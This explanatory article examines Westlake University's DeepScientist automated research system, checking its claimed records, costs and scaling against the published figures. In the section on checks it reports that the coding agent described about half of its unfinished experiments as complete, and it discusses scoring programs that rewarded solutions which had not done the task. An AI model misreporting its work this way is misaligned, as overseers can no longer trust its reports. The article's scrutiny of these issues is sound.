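# DeepScientist: Westlake University's 2025 automated research system and how to judge its claims

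## What DeepScientist is and what its authors claimed

DeepScientist is a system from Westlake University in Hangzhou, China, that carries out machine-learning research with little human direction. It consists of agents, which are language models that use tools and work through many steps without a person prompting each one. The agents read papers, propose new methods, write code to test them, and draft a paper when a test succeeds. Weng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) reported in *DeepScientist* that the system had devised methods that outperformed the best human-designed ones on three AI research tasks.

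The group gave DeepScientist 16 Nvidia H800s, graphics processors made for AI work, for month-long runs. The runs used more than 20,000 GPU hours in total, enough to run all 16 processors nonstop for at least 52 days. The system came up with about 5,000 ideas and tested about 1,100, of which only 21 improved on the existing method.

Researchers in this field measure improvement on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test cases with a scoring rule, so that anyone can compare two methods on the same cases. The existing method in a comparison is the baseline, and the published method with the best known score is the state of the art, or SOTA. Weng and colleagues reported gains over the human state of the art of 183.7% in tracing the failures of AI systems, 1.9% in the speed of text generation and 7.9% in detecting machine-written text. These are relative gains, calculated by dividing the improvement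 by the old score.

The first figure is a relative gain, and it is very large because the starting score was so low. On the test in question, the older method found the right answer in 16.67% of cases and the new one in 47.46%, a rise of about 31 percentage points. A trade-press report of 9 October, Pandaily's *World's First Fully Automated AI Scientist Debuts!* (2025), turned the figure into a headline about outperforming humans by 183.7%. No person took the test, however. Human experts wrote its answer key, and human researchers designed the older method, which was a way of prompting a language model.

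### Earlier systems

Researchers have tried to automate discovery since at least the 1970s, with programs such as the Automated Mathematician. Language models made it feasible to try to automate the whole process, from first idea to finished manuscript. *The AI Scientist* (2024) introduced what its developers called the first fully automated pipeline for this, at about $15 a paper.

A second version went through real peer review the next year. Sakana AI's *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (2025) describes how the company submitted three machine-written papers to a workshop at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the field's three leading conferences. People supplied a broad topic and chose which papers to submit, and the system did the rest. One paper, which reported a negative result, received an average score of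 6.33, above the usual threshold for acceptance. The other two scored below it, and the company withdrew the successful paper, as agreed beforehand. Such workshops accept 60 to 70% of submissions, compared with 20 to 30% at the main conferences, and Sakana AI's own researchers thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main ICLR track. The abstract of *The AI Scientist-v2* concedes that the system still had trouble producing novel, high-impact ideas.

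Other groups were building similar systems by then. *AI-Researcher*, by Tang, Xia and colleagues at the University of Hong Kong, presented a system that takes 10 to 15 reference papers from a user and produces an idea, working code and a manuscript. The company Intology released Zochi in 2025 with the same general aim. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind described in May 2025, is a narrower system, a coding agent that improves programs through large-scale trial and error.

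Weng and colleagues objected that the paper-writing systems had no set goal rooted in a recognised problem, so they recombined known ideas blindly and produced work that human readers found naive. (Tang and colleagues make much the same criticism of the idea generators that came before their own.) Weng and colleagues also objected that AlphaEvolve optimises within an accepted framework without changing the framework's assumptions. They class that as engineering, and use "discovery" for work that starts from a limitation in the best existing method and ends with a fundamentally different method.

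This distinction is hard to apply in advance, because Weng and colleagues define DeepScientist's objective as finding the method that most improves a target score, and AlphaEvolve also searches for whatever raises a score. Any difference in kind would have to appear in the methods DeepScientist found.

### The three tasks and where each began

For each task, the group took a recent, well-regarded method, reproduced it by hand, and had DeepScientist try to improve on it. They wanted frontier tasks that other researchers cared about and that people could supervise.

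The largest gain came in failure attribution, the task of identifying which agent in a multi-agent system caused a failure, and at which step. A multi-agent system is a team of language models that share a job. Suppose a team has to find the cost of four museum tickets. At step 3 the browsing agent opens last year's price list, and at step 6 another agent correctly multiplies the old price by four. The correct attribution for the wrong answer is the browsing agent at step 3.

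Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) defined this idea precisely in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ′ be the same run after someone corrects the action of agent i at step t and the later steps adjust to the correction. The error at (i, t) is decisive if Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts as the cause. Their benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours marking the agent and step responsible for each failure.

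DeepScientist began from All-at-Once, one of three methods in that same paper, which was a spotlight at ICML 2025 (the International Conference on Machine Learning). All-at-Once prompts a language model with the complete log of the failed run to name the agent and step that caused the failure. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, it was the best of the three at naming the agent, getting a little over half right. It was the worst at naming the step, and on average did worse than random guessing. The 183.7% gain is in naming the step.

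The second task was to make language models generate text faster. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each one it has to move billions of parameters between parts of the processor's memory, which takes longer than the arithmetic. Speculative decoding saves time by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check all the guesses in one pass. If the guess for a line of code is "i in range(" and the model would have written "i in zip(", the pass confirms "i" and "in" and supplies "zip", producing three tokens in roughly the time normally needed for one.

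At every step, a language model ranks several candidates for the next token, and ordinary methods discard all but the top one. *Turning Trash into Treasure* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Token Recycling, which stores these candidates in a table of under two megabytes and uses them as guesses later. When "guest" appears again, for example, the table already has "speaker" as a possible continuation. The method requires no extra training and roughly doubles the speed of ordinary generation. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at ACL 2025, a leading conference in computational linguistics. DeepScientist started from Token Recycling and measured speed in tokens per second on MBPP, a collection of programming exercises. Its 1.9% gain is on top of the doubling from Token Recycling.

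The starting point for detecting machine-written text was the method in *Fast-DetectGPT* (2023), which appeared at ICLR 2024. It is a zero-shot detector, meaning it isn't trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. It relies on the fact that machines tend to choose words that a language model rates as probable, and people do so less. *Glimpse* (2024), a later paper on the same approach, gives an example: after the word "President", a model might give "Joe" a probability of 0.37, "Biden" 0.24 and "Donald" 0.11. A text that consistently uses the likely options looks machine-written. To score a text, the detector takes the log-probability of each word, subtracts the average expected under the model at that position, adds up the differences and divides the sum by its expected standard deviation. It classifies the text as machine-written if the score is above a chosen threshold.

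The benchmark was *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), which contains over 6 million generated texts from 11 models in 8 domains, including texts altered to fool detectors. The measure is AUROC, the chance that a detector gives a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human-written one; 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. DeepScientist started from Fast-DetectGPT, which was co-written by Yue Zhang, the senior author of the DeepScientist paper. The 7.9% gain, however, is over Binoculars, a 2024 detector that compares the predictions of two language models and scored slightly higher on RAID than Fast-DetectGPT (0.800 against 0.792).

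### What the authors claimed, and when

The new methods came out before the system did. *T-Detect* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) described a first detector in July, *AI-Generated Text Is Non-Stationary* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) described a second in August, and *Abduct, Act, Predict* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presented the method for failure attribution in September. The main paper is dated 30 September 2025, and the work became a poster at ICLR 2026. The abstract of the conference version, *DeepScientist* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), makes a somewhat stronger claim than the original. It describes all the methods the system beat as the state of the art of 2025, although Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both appeared at conferences in 2024.

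These papers make five claims, and evidence for one often doesn't support the next. The simplest is that DeepScientist beat the existing records. Readers can check this claim against the published scores and the choice of methods it was compared with.

Weng and colleagues plotted the RAID scores of detectors by date and concluded that two weeks of the system's work was comparable to three years of human research. By day 3, DeepScientist had brought Fast-DetectGPT close to the best zero-shot score. By day 11 it had passed the best detector trained on labelled examples, and on day 14 it improved again. This comparison is doubtful. The human timescale counts calendar time between papers by separate groups, and most of the human methods on the chart are older than RAID itself, so nobody designed them to do well on it. DeepScientist worked only on that benchmark and had Fast-DetectGPT from the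 first day. The most recent human entry, Glimpse, is a technique for using proprietary models in detection, but its score in the comparison comes from running it on Falcon-7B, a small open model.

A minor adjustment can also set a record, so the claim of novelty has to be judged separately from the scores. Weng and colleagues maintain that the system redesigned the core of each method and did not just combine existing techniques. To check this, someone who knows the related literature has to read each method and work out which assumption it replaced and whether anyone had replaced it before.

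Weng and colleagues call the discovery process fully autonomous, but they also report that people selected and reproduced the starting methods, and that three human experts checked outputs and filtered out hallucinations (false statements that the models had made up). The three method papers claim less autonomy. Each lists DeepScientist as first author and carries a notice that the system did approximately 95% of the work while the human authors supervised, but the notice gives no basis for the percentage. It also warns that errors may remain, and at least one did, since the August paper credits T-Detect to "West et al." although T-Detect has no author called West.

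The last claim is that discovery scales with computing power. In a separate one-week experiment, the group assigned each processor a different limitation of the starting method and let them all share results through a common database. Four processors produced one idea that beat its baseline, and sixteen produced eleven. Weng and colleagues call the relationship near-linear and suspect that the shared database helped, because failures in one line of work could inform the others. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at about three processors, which fits their remark that minimal resources yielded nothing. But the counts are small, and the experiment didn't go beyond sixteen processors. It also counted any idea that beat its baseline, however narrowly, so the eleven results may include far fewer discoveries.

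## How a run works, what people check and what it costs

DeepScientist treats research as a search in which every test takes a lot of resources. Weng and colleagues give each possible research method I a value f(I), which in their experiments is its benchmark score. Nobody knows f(I) until someone writes the code and runs it, so the group borrowed the framework of Bayesian optimization. In that framework, a surrogate model that takes few resources to run estimates how well each untested option would do, and a selection rule uses those estimates to choose the next test. DeepScientist's surrogate model is a language model that scores ideas.

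### From an idea to a paper

Each round starts from the Findings Memory, a database of human-written papers and code and the system's own ideas, failed trials and successes. It grows to thousands of records, too many for a language model to read at once, so a retrieval program selects 15. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reads them, looks for a limitation in the best existing method and proposes a batch of ideas for overcoming it. In failure attribution, for example, it identified that All-at-Once doesn't check whether a different action would have made the run succeed. One resulting idea was to have the model propose a correction and predict whether the corrected run would succeed.

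The surrogate model then gives each idea three whole-number scores from 0 to 100, for utility, quality and exploration value (how much the system might learn from trying it). The system stores the ideas and their scores in the memory, and the selection rule picks one idea for a real experiment.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 does the programming through a tool called Claude Code. The system copies the baseline's code into a new folder, and the model plans its changes, reads the code, edits it and runs the experiment. The model can search the internet for papers and code, but it can't alter files outside the folder. The system saves the result in its memory whether or not the idea worked, so later rounds can use it.

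An idea that beats the baseline becomes a Progress Finding and moves to the last stage. There, agents design further experiments, such as ablations, which remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, and tests on new datasets. Another agent gathers the results and writes a paper. Weng and colleagues decided not to release the code for this stage, because they feared people would use it to mass-produce credible-looking papers without checking them.

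### How the system chooses what to test

The selection rule is a version of the upper confidence bound, or UCB, which adds a bonus for uncertainty to an option's expected value. The system tests the idea with the largest total

w_u·v_u + w_q·v_q + κ·v_e

where v_u, v_q and v_e are the scores for utility, quality and exploration value, and w_u, w_q and κ are their weights. The group set all three weights to 1 in every experiment.

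Suppose one idea scores 80 for utility, 70 for quality and 20 for exploration value, and another scores 60, 60 and 65. With the three scores weighted equally, the totals are 170 and 185, so the system tests the second idea. If κ, the weight on exploration value, were 0.2, the totals would be 154 and 133, and the system would test the first. The two ideas tie at κ = 2/3, where the second idea's 45-point advantage in exploration value, once weighted, offsets its 30-point deficit in the other scores.

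The formula resembles the standard one, but its last term means something different. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which the surrogate is a statistical model, commonly a Gaussian process, that computes a range of likely outcomes for each option. The range is wide where there are few data and narrows as results come in nearby. The selection rule can then add a multiple of that uncertainty to the expected value. In DeepScientist, v_e is a language model's estimate of how much there is to learn. The estimate may be good, but no calculation lowers it as evidence accumulates, and an experiment's result can't show that a score of 65 should have been 40.

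Later work suggests that computed predictions can help a lot, at least on simple problems. In *BayesEvolve*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a language model search for the lowest point of five mathematical functions, with 100 evaluations per run. One version gave the model a summary of recent trials, much as DeepScientist gives its models past findings. Another gave it predictions from a Gaussian process, which also chose the next point to test. The summary version finished at 0.425 and the Gaussian process version at 0.195, where lower is better. An ordinary Bayesian optimizer with no language model reached 0.229, so most of the advantage seems to come from the statistics.

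The same experiments cast doubt on the importance of the exploration bonus. When Wu and colleagues removed it and selected on predicted value alone, the final score was 0.177, compared with 0.174 for their best version, a difference much smaller than the standard errors of about 0.045. Their computed uncertainties were also too small, so ranges that should have contained the true value about 68% of the time did so only 43% of the time. But they could measure that error because their method made actual predictions. It's unclear how far this carries over to DeepScientist, because a Gaussian process needs a measure of distance between options. Unlike points on a mathematical function, research ideas written in prose don't come with one.

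Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDiscover*, object to fixing a search rule before the run begins. They cite Gupta and colleagues, who compared 30 fixed strategies and found none reliably better than a simple baseline across models and problems. In AgentDiscover, a coding agent consults a database of past attempts and decides what to revisit, and it may use a UCB rule or ignore it. When asked to speed up a program for a simulated processor, the system cut the running time to 960 cycles, while the best of four rivals reached 1,098 with the same model and budget.

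That result isn't conclusive, because it comes from a single run and DeepScientist wasn't among the rivals tested. CORAL, which also lets agents direct the search, reached only 1,148 cycles and did worse than a system with more prescribed rules. Farahbakhsh and colleagues attribute their advantage over CORAL to more efficient handling of the agent's memory, so freedom from a fixed rule may be only part of the explanation.

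### What people and programs checked

As a first check, the group reproduced each baseline themselves. They kept the test scripts and logs, so DeepScientist began with code that was known to work. This matters because a badly reproduced baseline is easy to beat. Reproducing baselines is also skilled work that the system didn't have to do. *Scientist World* (2026) describes a way to automate this step for many papers. The method is to reproduce a paper's result, define what would count as progress without shortcuts, and have independent agents verify the task before any system attempts it.

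In the next check, DeepScientist automatically reran the main script each time the coding agent reported that an attempt was complete. It did this because about half of the agent's first attempts hadn't finished, due to time limits inside Claude Code, but the agent still reported many of them as complete.

Running a script again can expose an unfinished experiment, but it can't show that the script measures the right thing. If a coding agent has made a test easier by mistake, the second run will reproduce the mistake. Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that several scoring programs from earlier work gave high scores to solutions that hadn't done the task. On one signal-processing problem, their own system scored 0.926 under the original scoring program and 0.795 under the corrected one. They kept the scoring program on a server that the agent couldn't alter. Their results come from other benchmarks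 and aren't evidence that DeepScientist's agent gamed its tests.

DeepScientist relied on its three human experts to catch errors of this kind. Weng and colleagues report that these supervisors manually inspected all experimental results. With about 1,100 trials, that is about 370 results each if they shared the work equally. The value of the check depends on whether they read the code behind a result or only its logs and final score.

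### How often trials succeeded

The three tasks had very different success rates. In the table, a trial is an idea the system tested, and a success is a trial that beat the baseline.

| Task | Ideas | Trials | Successes | Successes per trial |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failure attribution | 1,077 | 196 | 12 | 6.1% |
| Detecting machine-written text | 2,472 | 600 | 7 | 1.2% |
| Faster text generation | 1,330 | 312 | 2 | 0.6% |
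| All three | 4,879 | 1,108 | 21 | 1.9% |

Failure attribution produced more than half of the successes from less than a fifth of the trials, possibly because its baseline's low score left a lot of room for improvement. Token Recycling had already doubled the speed of text generation, and the system improved on it only twice in 312 attempts.

Many of the failed trials never properly tested their ideas. The group's experts examined 300 failed trials and found that about 60% had stopped early because of coding errors. Most of the rest ran properly but made no difference or made the score worse. If the sample is typical, only about 450 of the 1,108 trials tested their idea properly, and the success rate among those was closer to 5%. Better programming might have produced more discoveries from the same ideas, though the ideas whose code crashed may have been harder to implement.

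The group also tested whether its selection step helped. It tested 100 randomly chosen ideas for each task and found a success rate of "effectively zero", compared with about 1 to 3% for the ideas the system had selected. Weng and colleagues conclude that intelligent filtering is essential.

A hundred trials is a small sample for events this rare. If random ideas succeeded as often as selected ones, 100 random trials would still produce no successes 31% of the time in text detection and 53% of the time in text generation, calculated from the counts in the table. A zero on either task is weak evidence that selection helped. In failure attribution, 100 trials would produce about six successes on the same assumption, and the chance of none is around 0.2%. If the count there really was zero, selection very probably helped on that task.

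Even so, the experiment compares the whole selection step with picking at random, so it can't show whether the exploration bonus helped, or whether a simpler rule, such as taking the idea with the highest utility score, would have done as well.

### Checking the budget

Weng and colleagues put the total cost at approximately $100,000, or roughly $4,800 for each success. They also give unit costs, which add up to about half as much:

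- 5,000 ideas at $5 each cost $25,000.
- 1,100 trials at $20 each cost $22,000.
- 21 successes at $150 each, for extra experiments and a written paper, cost $3,150.

The sum is $50,150. The $20 per trial covers only the use of Claude, so the missing $50,000 may have paid for processors. Spread over 20,000 GPU hours, it would come to $2.50 an hour, which is a plausible rental price. Some of it may also have paid for side experiments, such as the 300 random trials, which would have cost another $6,000 at $20 each.

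The processor time is harder to reconcile. Weng and colleagues state that a trial took about one GPU hour, and elsewhere give an average of 70 minutes. At that rate, 1,100 trials need between 1,100 and 1,300 GPU hours, yet the reported total is over 20,000. There are several possible explanations:

- The total may count all the time for which the group had the processors, including long periods when they sat idle while language models elsewhere thought up ideas and wrote code. In that case they were busy with trials only about 6% of the time.
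- A trial may have occupied more than one processor. The paper describes one copy of the system per processor, but its appendix gives each trial "a single H800 server", and the group's servers had eight processors each. Eight processors for 70 minutes per trial would account for about 10,300 hours.
- The total may include other work, such as the extra experiments on successful ideas and the separate scaling experiment. A week each with 4, 8 and 16 processors adds about 4,700 hours.

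The discrepancy also affects a claim about efficiency. Weng and colleagues estimate that testing all 5,000 ideas would have taken over 100,000 GPU hours, compared with the 20,000 they used. Their estimate assumes around 20 hours per idea. At one hour per trial, testing everything would have taken about 5,000 hours, a quarter of what the project used. Selection reduced the number of trials by a factor of four to five, but the saving in hours depends on which figure for hours per trial is right.

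The appendix almost certainly understates the H800's speed. Weng and colleagues give it as about 2 TFLOPS, or 2 trillion operations per second, in 16-bit arithmetic, and calculate that a 70-minute trial uses about 10^16 operations. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, and NVIDIA lists the H100's top 16-bit speed as 1,979 TFLOPS, or about half that without a shortcut for data with many zeros. The group may have written "tera" where it meant "peta", which is a thousand times larger. At the listed top speed, 70 minutes would allow roughly 8 × 10^18 operations, though real programs run well below that speed. The error doesn't affect the benchmark scores, and correcting it would strengthen the group's argument that tests require a lot of computation.

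### Does more computing power bring more discoveries?

Weng and colleagues base the near-linear relationship they report on three counts. They found one success with 4 processors, four with 8 and eleven with 16. A straight line between the first and last counts would predict 4.3 successes with 8 processors, close to the actual four. But successes rose elevenfold while processors rose only fourfold, so the yield per processor increased from 0.25 to 0.69. The group attributes the result to the shared database, which the parallel searches synchronised every five rounds.

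Chance could also explain this pattern. If sharing had no effect and every processor were equally productive, the 16 successes would split on average into 2.3, 4.6 and 9.1. The actual counts of 1, 4 and 11 are well within the normal variation around those figures (a chi-squared test gives a p-value of about 0.55). A run with 16 processors and no shared memory would help to show whether sharing made a difference.

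Farahbakhsh and colleagues made a related comparison with AgentDiscover, running it on a scheduling problem five times with one agent and five times with four agents that shared a database. The four agents found good solutions sooner, but their results were not clearly better than the single agent's for the same spending on models.

The largest run in the one-week experiment produced eleven successes in about 2,700 GPU hours, or one per 240 hours, while the project as a whole averaged one per 950. Early improvements on a baseline may be easier to find than later ones, in which case the one-week rate wouldn't last for a month.

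Weng, the lead author, doesn't expect the trend to continue indefinitely either. In 2025 he wrote on the project's code page that most of the computing power was being wasted on low-value ideas and that the next bottleneck would be the efficiency of the search, not its scale. He added that the gains from the new methods were often marginal.

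## Checking the three records

The 1.9% gain in text generation speed can fairly be called "marginal." The gains in failure attribution and text detection look much larger, but their size depends on which older method they are compared with and on what else changed along with the central idea.

### Failure attribution

DeepScientist's method for this task, A2P (short for "Abduct, Act, Predict"), is a more elaborate version of the All-at-Once prompt. The language model still reads the whole log of a failed run, but it now reasons in three stages. It first infers a hidden cause for a suspicious action, such as a false assumption, then specifies what the agent should have done instead, and finally simulates the next three to five turns to predict whether the task would have succeeded. In the museum example, the model would assume that the browsing agent had opened the current price list at step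 3 and predict that the later multiplication would then give the right answer.

These stages closely follow the definition of a decisive error, except that the language model predicts the outcome of the correction and nobody reruns the failed system to check.

Who&When has two parts. The first has 126 logs of at most 10 steps each, from teams of agents that an algorithm assembled. The second has 58 logs, some with 130 steps, from Magentic-One, a system that people designed. Weng and colleagues reported how often each method named the right step, and Zhang and colleagues had earlier calculated the scores for random guessing. In the step-by-step method, the model reads one step at a time until it finds a mistake. In binary search, the model repeatedly chooses which half of the remaining log contains the mistake.

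| Method | Algorithm-generated logs | Hand-crafted system's logs |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guessing | 19.06% | 4.16% |
| All-at-Once | 16.67% | 12.07% |
| Binary search | 28.57% | 13.79% |
| Step-by-step | 27.78% | 18.97% |
| A2P | 47.46% | 29.31% |

Most of these percentages convert to whole numbers of logs. On the hand-crafted system's logs, All-at-Once was right 7 times out of 58 and A2P 17 times. On the algorithm-generated logs, All-at-Once was right 21 times out of 126. A2P's 47.46% would be 59.8 logs, which is impossible in a single run. But it matches 299 correct answers in 630 attempts, or five passes through the 126 logs, and a note in the A2P paper gives the score as an average of five runs. The relative gain works out to 184.7%, so the published 183.7% is slightly wrong.

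Weng and colleagues ran both A2P and the older methods on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as do the commands on the project's code page, ResearAI's *A2P*. Using one model for both matters because Zhang and colleagues had used GPT-4o, and a change of model alone could have raised the scores. All-at-Once was also slightly better at naming the step in the rerun than in the original.

All-at-Once was a weak baseline, though. On the algorithm-generated logs, it did worse than random guessing. On the others, it got 7 of 58 right, the same 12.1% that *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports for always blaming the last step. A2P's relative gains over the best older method are 66% on the algorithm-generated logs and 55% on the others. Those are still large improvements, but the first is only about a third of the headline figure.

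The A2P paper also contains lower scores for what seems to be the same method. In one experiment, the group added formal criteria for what counts as a cause to the prompt, found no significant benefit and left them out of the final design. Without the criteria, A2P scored 43.81% on the algorithm-generated logs and 23.10% on the others. The 23.10% is an average of 13.4 correct logs per run, compared with 17 in the headline result and 11 for the step-by-step method. Weng and colleagues don't explain why these scores are lower than the headline ones. The headline result may come from a favourable run or a slightly different prompt.

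#### Where the improvement came from

Besides adding three stages of reasoning, A2P put a number and the agent's name in front of every turn in the log. When Weng and colleagues removed the numbers, accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs fell from 47.46% to 17.78%, almost back to the level of All-at-Once. Removing the first stage of reasoning reduced accuracy only to 41.11%, and removing the prediction stage only to 40.32%.

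One likely reason is that a model can recognise the mistake but miscount the steps. A2P named the right agent almost as often without step numbers (64.29%) as with them (65.40%). The group doesn't report a test of All-at-Once with numbered steps, which would show how much the reasoning added. If the losses from removing the two stages are additive, a numbered log without either stage would give about 34%, double the All-at-Once score.

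Later work supports the view that layout matters a great deal. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Bakish, Dudai and colleagues grouped consecutive steps by the same agent without changing the text. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on the algorithm-generated logs rose from 20.63% to 48.41%, a gain about as large as A2P's. This weakens the explanation that A2P's improvement came from causal reasoning, though it doesn't make the result itself false.

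#### Later scores on Who&When

Nobody seems to have published an independent rerun of A2P. Bakish and colleagues compare it with their own method, but the A2P scores they report match the original ones, and they name GPT-4o as the model, although the original experiments used gpt-oss-120b.

Other methods have since passed A2P on the algorithm-generated logs. Bakish and colleagues had a model build a graph of how each step influenced later ones, then explore the graph and check it against the log. This method scored 55.20% with Claude Opus 5. The same model scored 46.40% with the plain All-at-Once prompt, which lacks A2P's extra instructions, and that is close to A2P's score. SOAP, the method in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), reached 47.62%, or 60 of 126 logs.

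A2P's score of 29.31% on the hand-crafted system's logs held up better, as Bakish and colleagues only matched it. The trained method in *ReCast* (2026) reached 33.33% on those logs, but its 45.43% on the algorithm-generated logs was slightly below A2P's score. Bakish and colleagues' tables list a higher score of 41.38% on the hand-crafted system's logs for FAMAS, a 2025 method, but FAMAS had access to the correct answer to each task.

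A newer language model doesn't always help. In *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 22.28% across all 184 logs with the All-at-Once prompt. Adding hints from a small trained model raised this to 43.48%. A2P's two scores combine to about 41.7% on the same logs.

Small differences in score on this benchmark mean little. For a method that got 10 of the 58 logs right, *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* gives a 95% confidence interval of 8.6% to 27.6%. The labels are uncertain too. Zhang and colleagues' experts were unsure of 15 to 30% of their first-round answers and settled them by discussion. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that three experts who independently labeled a new set of logs disagreed about the failing step in up to about 60% of cases. A benchmark that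 accepts only one step per log therefore marks some reasonable answers as wrong.

The successor benchmark, Who&When Pro, has a different weakness. According to *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), always naming the final step as the point of failure beats GPT-4.1 on the benchmark's video tasks.

### Text generation speed

Token Recycling guesses the next tokens by looking up which tokens previously followed the current one. DeepScientist's method, ACRA, also looks for recurring patterns in the last few tokens and uses them to adjust the guess. In a program, for instance, many tokens can follow "in", but "for i in" narrows them down. Weng and colleagues describe this as giving the process a long-term memory. DeepScientist tried other ways to add such a memory, including a Kalman filter, a technique for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements, but most failed.

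ACRA raised the speed on MBPP from 190.25 to 193.90 tokens per second. At those rates, 10,000 tokens take 51.6 seconds instead of 52.6.

A difference this small could come from ordinary variation in running time, and the main paper gives only one speed for each method, with no range or standard deviation. Picking the fastest of many trials adds to the problem because it favors measurements that were high by chance. Suppose measured speeds vary with a standard deviation of 0.75%, and about 125 of the 312 trials on this task ran properly. Even if all 125 programs were exactly as fast as Token Recycling, the best one would appear about 1.9% faster, on average. Repeated runs of both methods on the same machine would show whether the difference is real.

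Weng and colleagues acknowledge that ACRA could probably achieve more in combination with established techniques such as layer skipping, which leaves out some of a model's calculations, and PagedAttention, which manages memory more efficiently. They chose not to combine them because they regard that as engineering, and they wanted DeepScientist to produce new knowledge. That reason is consistent, but it leaves ACRA's practical value unknown, because its advantage could grow, shrink or disappear in a system that already uses the other techniques.

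Speeds that other groups reported later can't easily show whether the record still stands. Tokens per second depends on the language model, the processor and the software, so a fair comparison requires running both methods on the same setup.

### Detecting machine-written text

AUROC depends only on the order of a detector's scores. Suppose three machine-written texts score 2.1, 1.4 and 0.3, and two human-written ones score 0.9 and −0.2. The machine-written text has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs of one machine-written and one human-written text, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Dividing all five scores by the same positive number would not change the AUROC.

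#### T-Detect

This property creates a problem for T-Detect, the first of DeepScientist's three detectors. Fast-DetectGPT's score is d / √V, where d is the sum of its word-by-word differences and V is the expected variance of that sum. Zhang and colleagues argued that texts altered to evade detection produce more extreme scores than a normal bell curve would predict. They therefore based T-Detect on Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails, and gave this formula:

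T-Detect score = d / √(V · ν/(ν − 2))

The number ν controls how heavy the tails are, and the group set it to 5, which makes the extra factor √(5/3), or about 1.29, for every text. T-Detect's score is Fast-DetectGPT's score divided by 1.29, so its ranking and AUROC must be the same as Fast-DetectGPT's. The change also doesn't reduce the influence of extreme values, because it shrinks all scores by the same factor.

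Yet Zhang and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.798 on RAID for T-Detect and 0.792 for Fast-DetectGPT. Something other than the main formula must have caused the difference. One possible cause is the different denominator in the paper's appendix, √(ν/(ν − 2)) · V, where V is outside the square root. Dividing by V instead of √V can change the ranking. For example, a text with d = 30 and V = 100 scores 2.32 under the main formula, and a text with d = 12 and V = 25 scores 1.86. Under the appendix formula, they score 0.23 and 0.37, which reverses their order.

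The released code should show which formula produced the published scores. If it was the one in the appendix, T-Detect is a real change to Fast-DetectGPT, but the t-distribution didn't improve the ranking. In both formulas, ν only multiplies every score by a constant, so changing it couldn't have affected the AUROC. The group tested values of ν from 3 to 7, got an AUROC of 0.8067 or 0.8068 every time, and took this as evidence of robustness.

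T-Detect didn't set a record on its own, since Binoculars scored 0.800. It was faster than Binoculars, but so was Fast-DetectGPT. Zhang and colleagues reported that T-Detect ran 1.9% faster than Fast-DetectGPT, although the two do essentially the same calculation. The difference was probably noise, because the standard deviation of Fast-DetectGPT's running time was about 2.4% of its average. These measurements come from a different task and different hardware than ACRA's, but they show that a gain the size of ACRA's can appear without any real improvement.

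#### TDT

The second detector, TDT, changes more. It treats the word-by-word differences as a signal, like a sound recording, instead of reducing the text to one number as Fast-DetectGPT does. It applies a wavelet transform, which measures how strongly a signal fluctuates at different places and over different lengths. TDT then combines the results into three numbers, for fluctuations over short, medium and long stretches of text.

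TDT's final classifier doesn't receive the location of the anomalies, although Weng and colleagues argued that this information is what makes TDT work. Each of the three numbers is a sum over every position in the text, so a burst of unusual words in the middle would give nearly the same result as an identical burst near the end. TDT can still use the size and length of the fluctuations.

TDT scored an AUROC of 0.855 on RAID, well above Binoculars' 0.800. But the comparison isn't equal, because TDT trains a support vector machine, a type of classifier, on labelled examples from the benchmark's development set, while Binoculars is zero-shot and needs no such training. The group used the same examples to choose a threshold for Binoculars, but a threshold can't change its AUROC. The main paper calls TDT zero-shot even though it trains on labelled examples.

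RADAR, an earlier human-designed detector trained on labelled examples, scored 0.828 in the same table. TDT's relative gain over RADAR is 3.3%, less than half the 6.9% listed as its improvement over the best rival. RADAR also beat TDT on books, news and Reddit posts, yet the table lists gains for TDT over the best rival in those categories too. RADAR is older than RAID, though, so it was not trained on that benchmark's examples. At a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human-written texts, TDT caught 57.5% of the machine-written ones, Binoculars 55.1% and RADAR 42.0%.

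TDT outscored the best zero-shot rivals on a second benchmark, HART. It scored 0.825 against their 0.780 on plain machine-written text, 0.812 against 0.712 on paraphrased text, and 0.891 against 0.870 on text edited to seem more human. The large gain on paraphrased text suggests that TDT's measurements are useful beyond RAID, even if training accounts for part of the improvement.

The evidence that TDT works on text from other language models is less reliable. Weng and colleagues tested it on text from Qwen3-0.6B, a small Alibaba model. In their HART results, the scores for English news are identical to those for Spanish news in another table, and the scores for scientific papers are identical to those for Arabic news. This holds for all four detectors at all three levels, so at least one table must have the wrong labels or data. Their RAID test on Qwen's text doesn't have this problem, and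 TDT scored 0.724 on it, against 0.681 for Binoculars.

#### PA-Detect and the strongest human-designed rival

The third detector, PA-Detect, produced the headline gain of 7.9%. It adds phase congruency, a technique that looks for places where fluctuations of different lengths line up. Its AUROC of 0.863 means it orders about 63 more pairs correctly per 1,000 than Binoculars does. The main paper calls PA-Detect zero-shot, but it also calls TDT zero-shot, so the label doesn't show whether PA-Detect trains a classifier.

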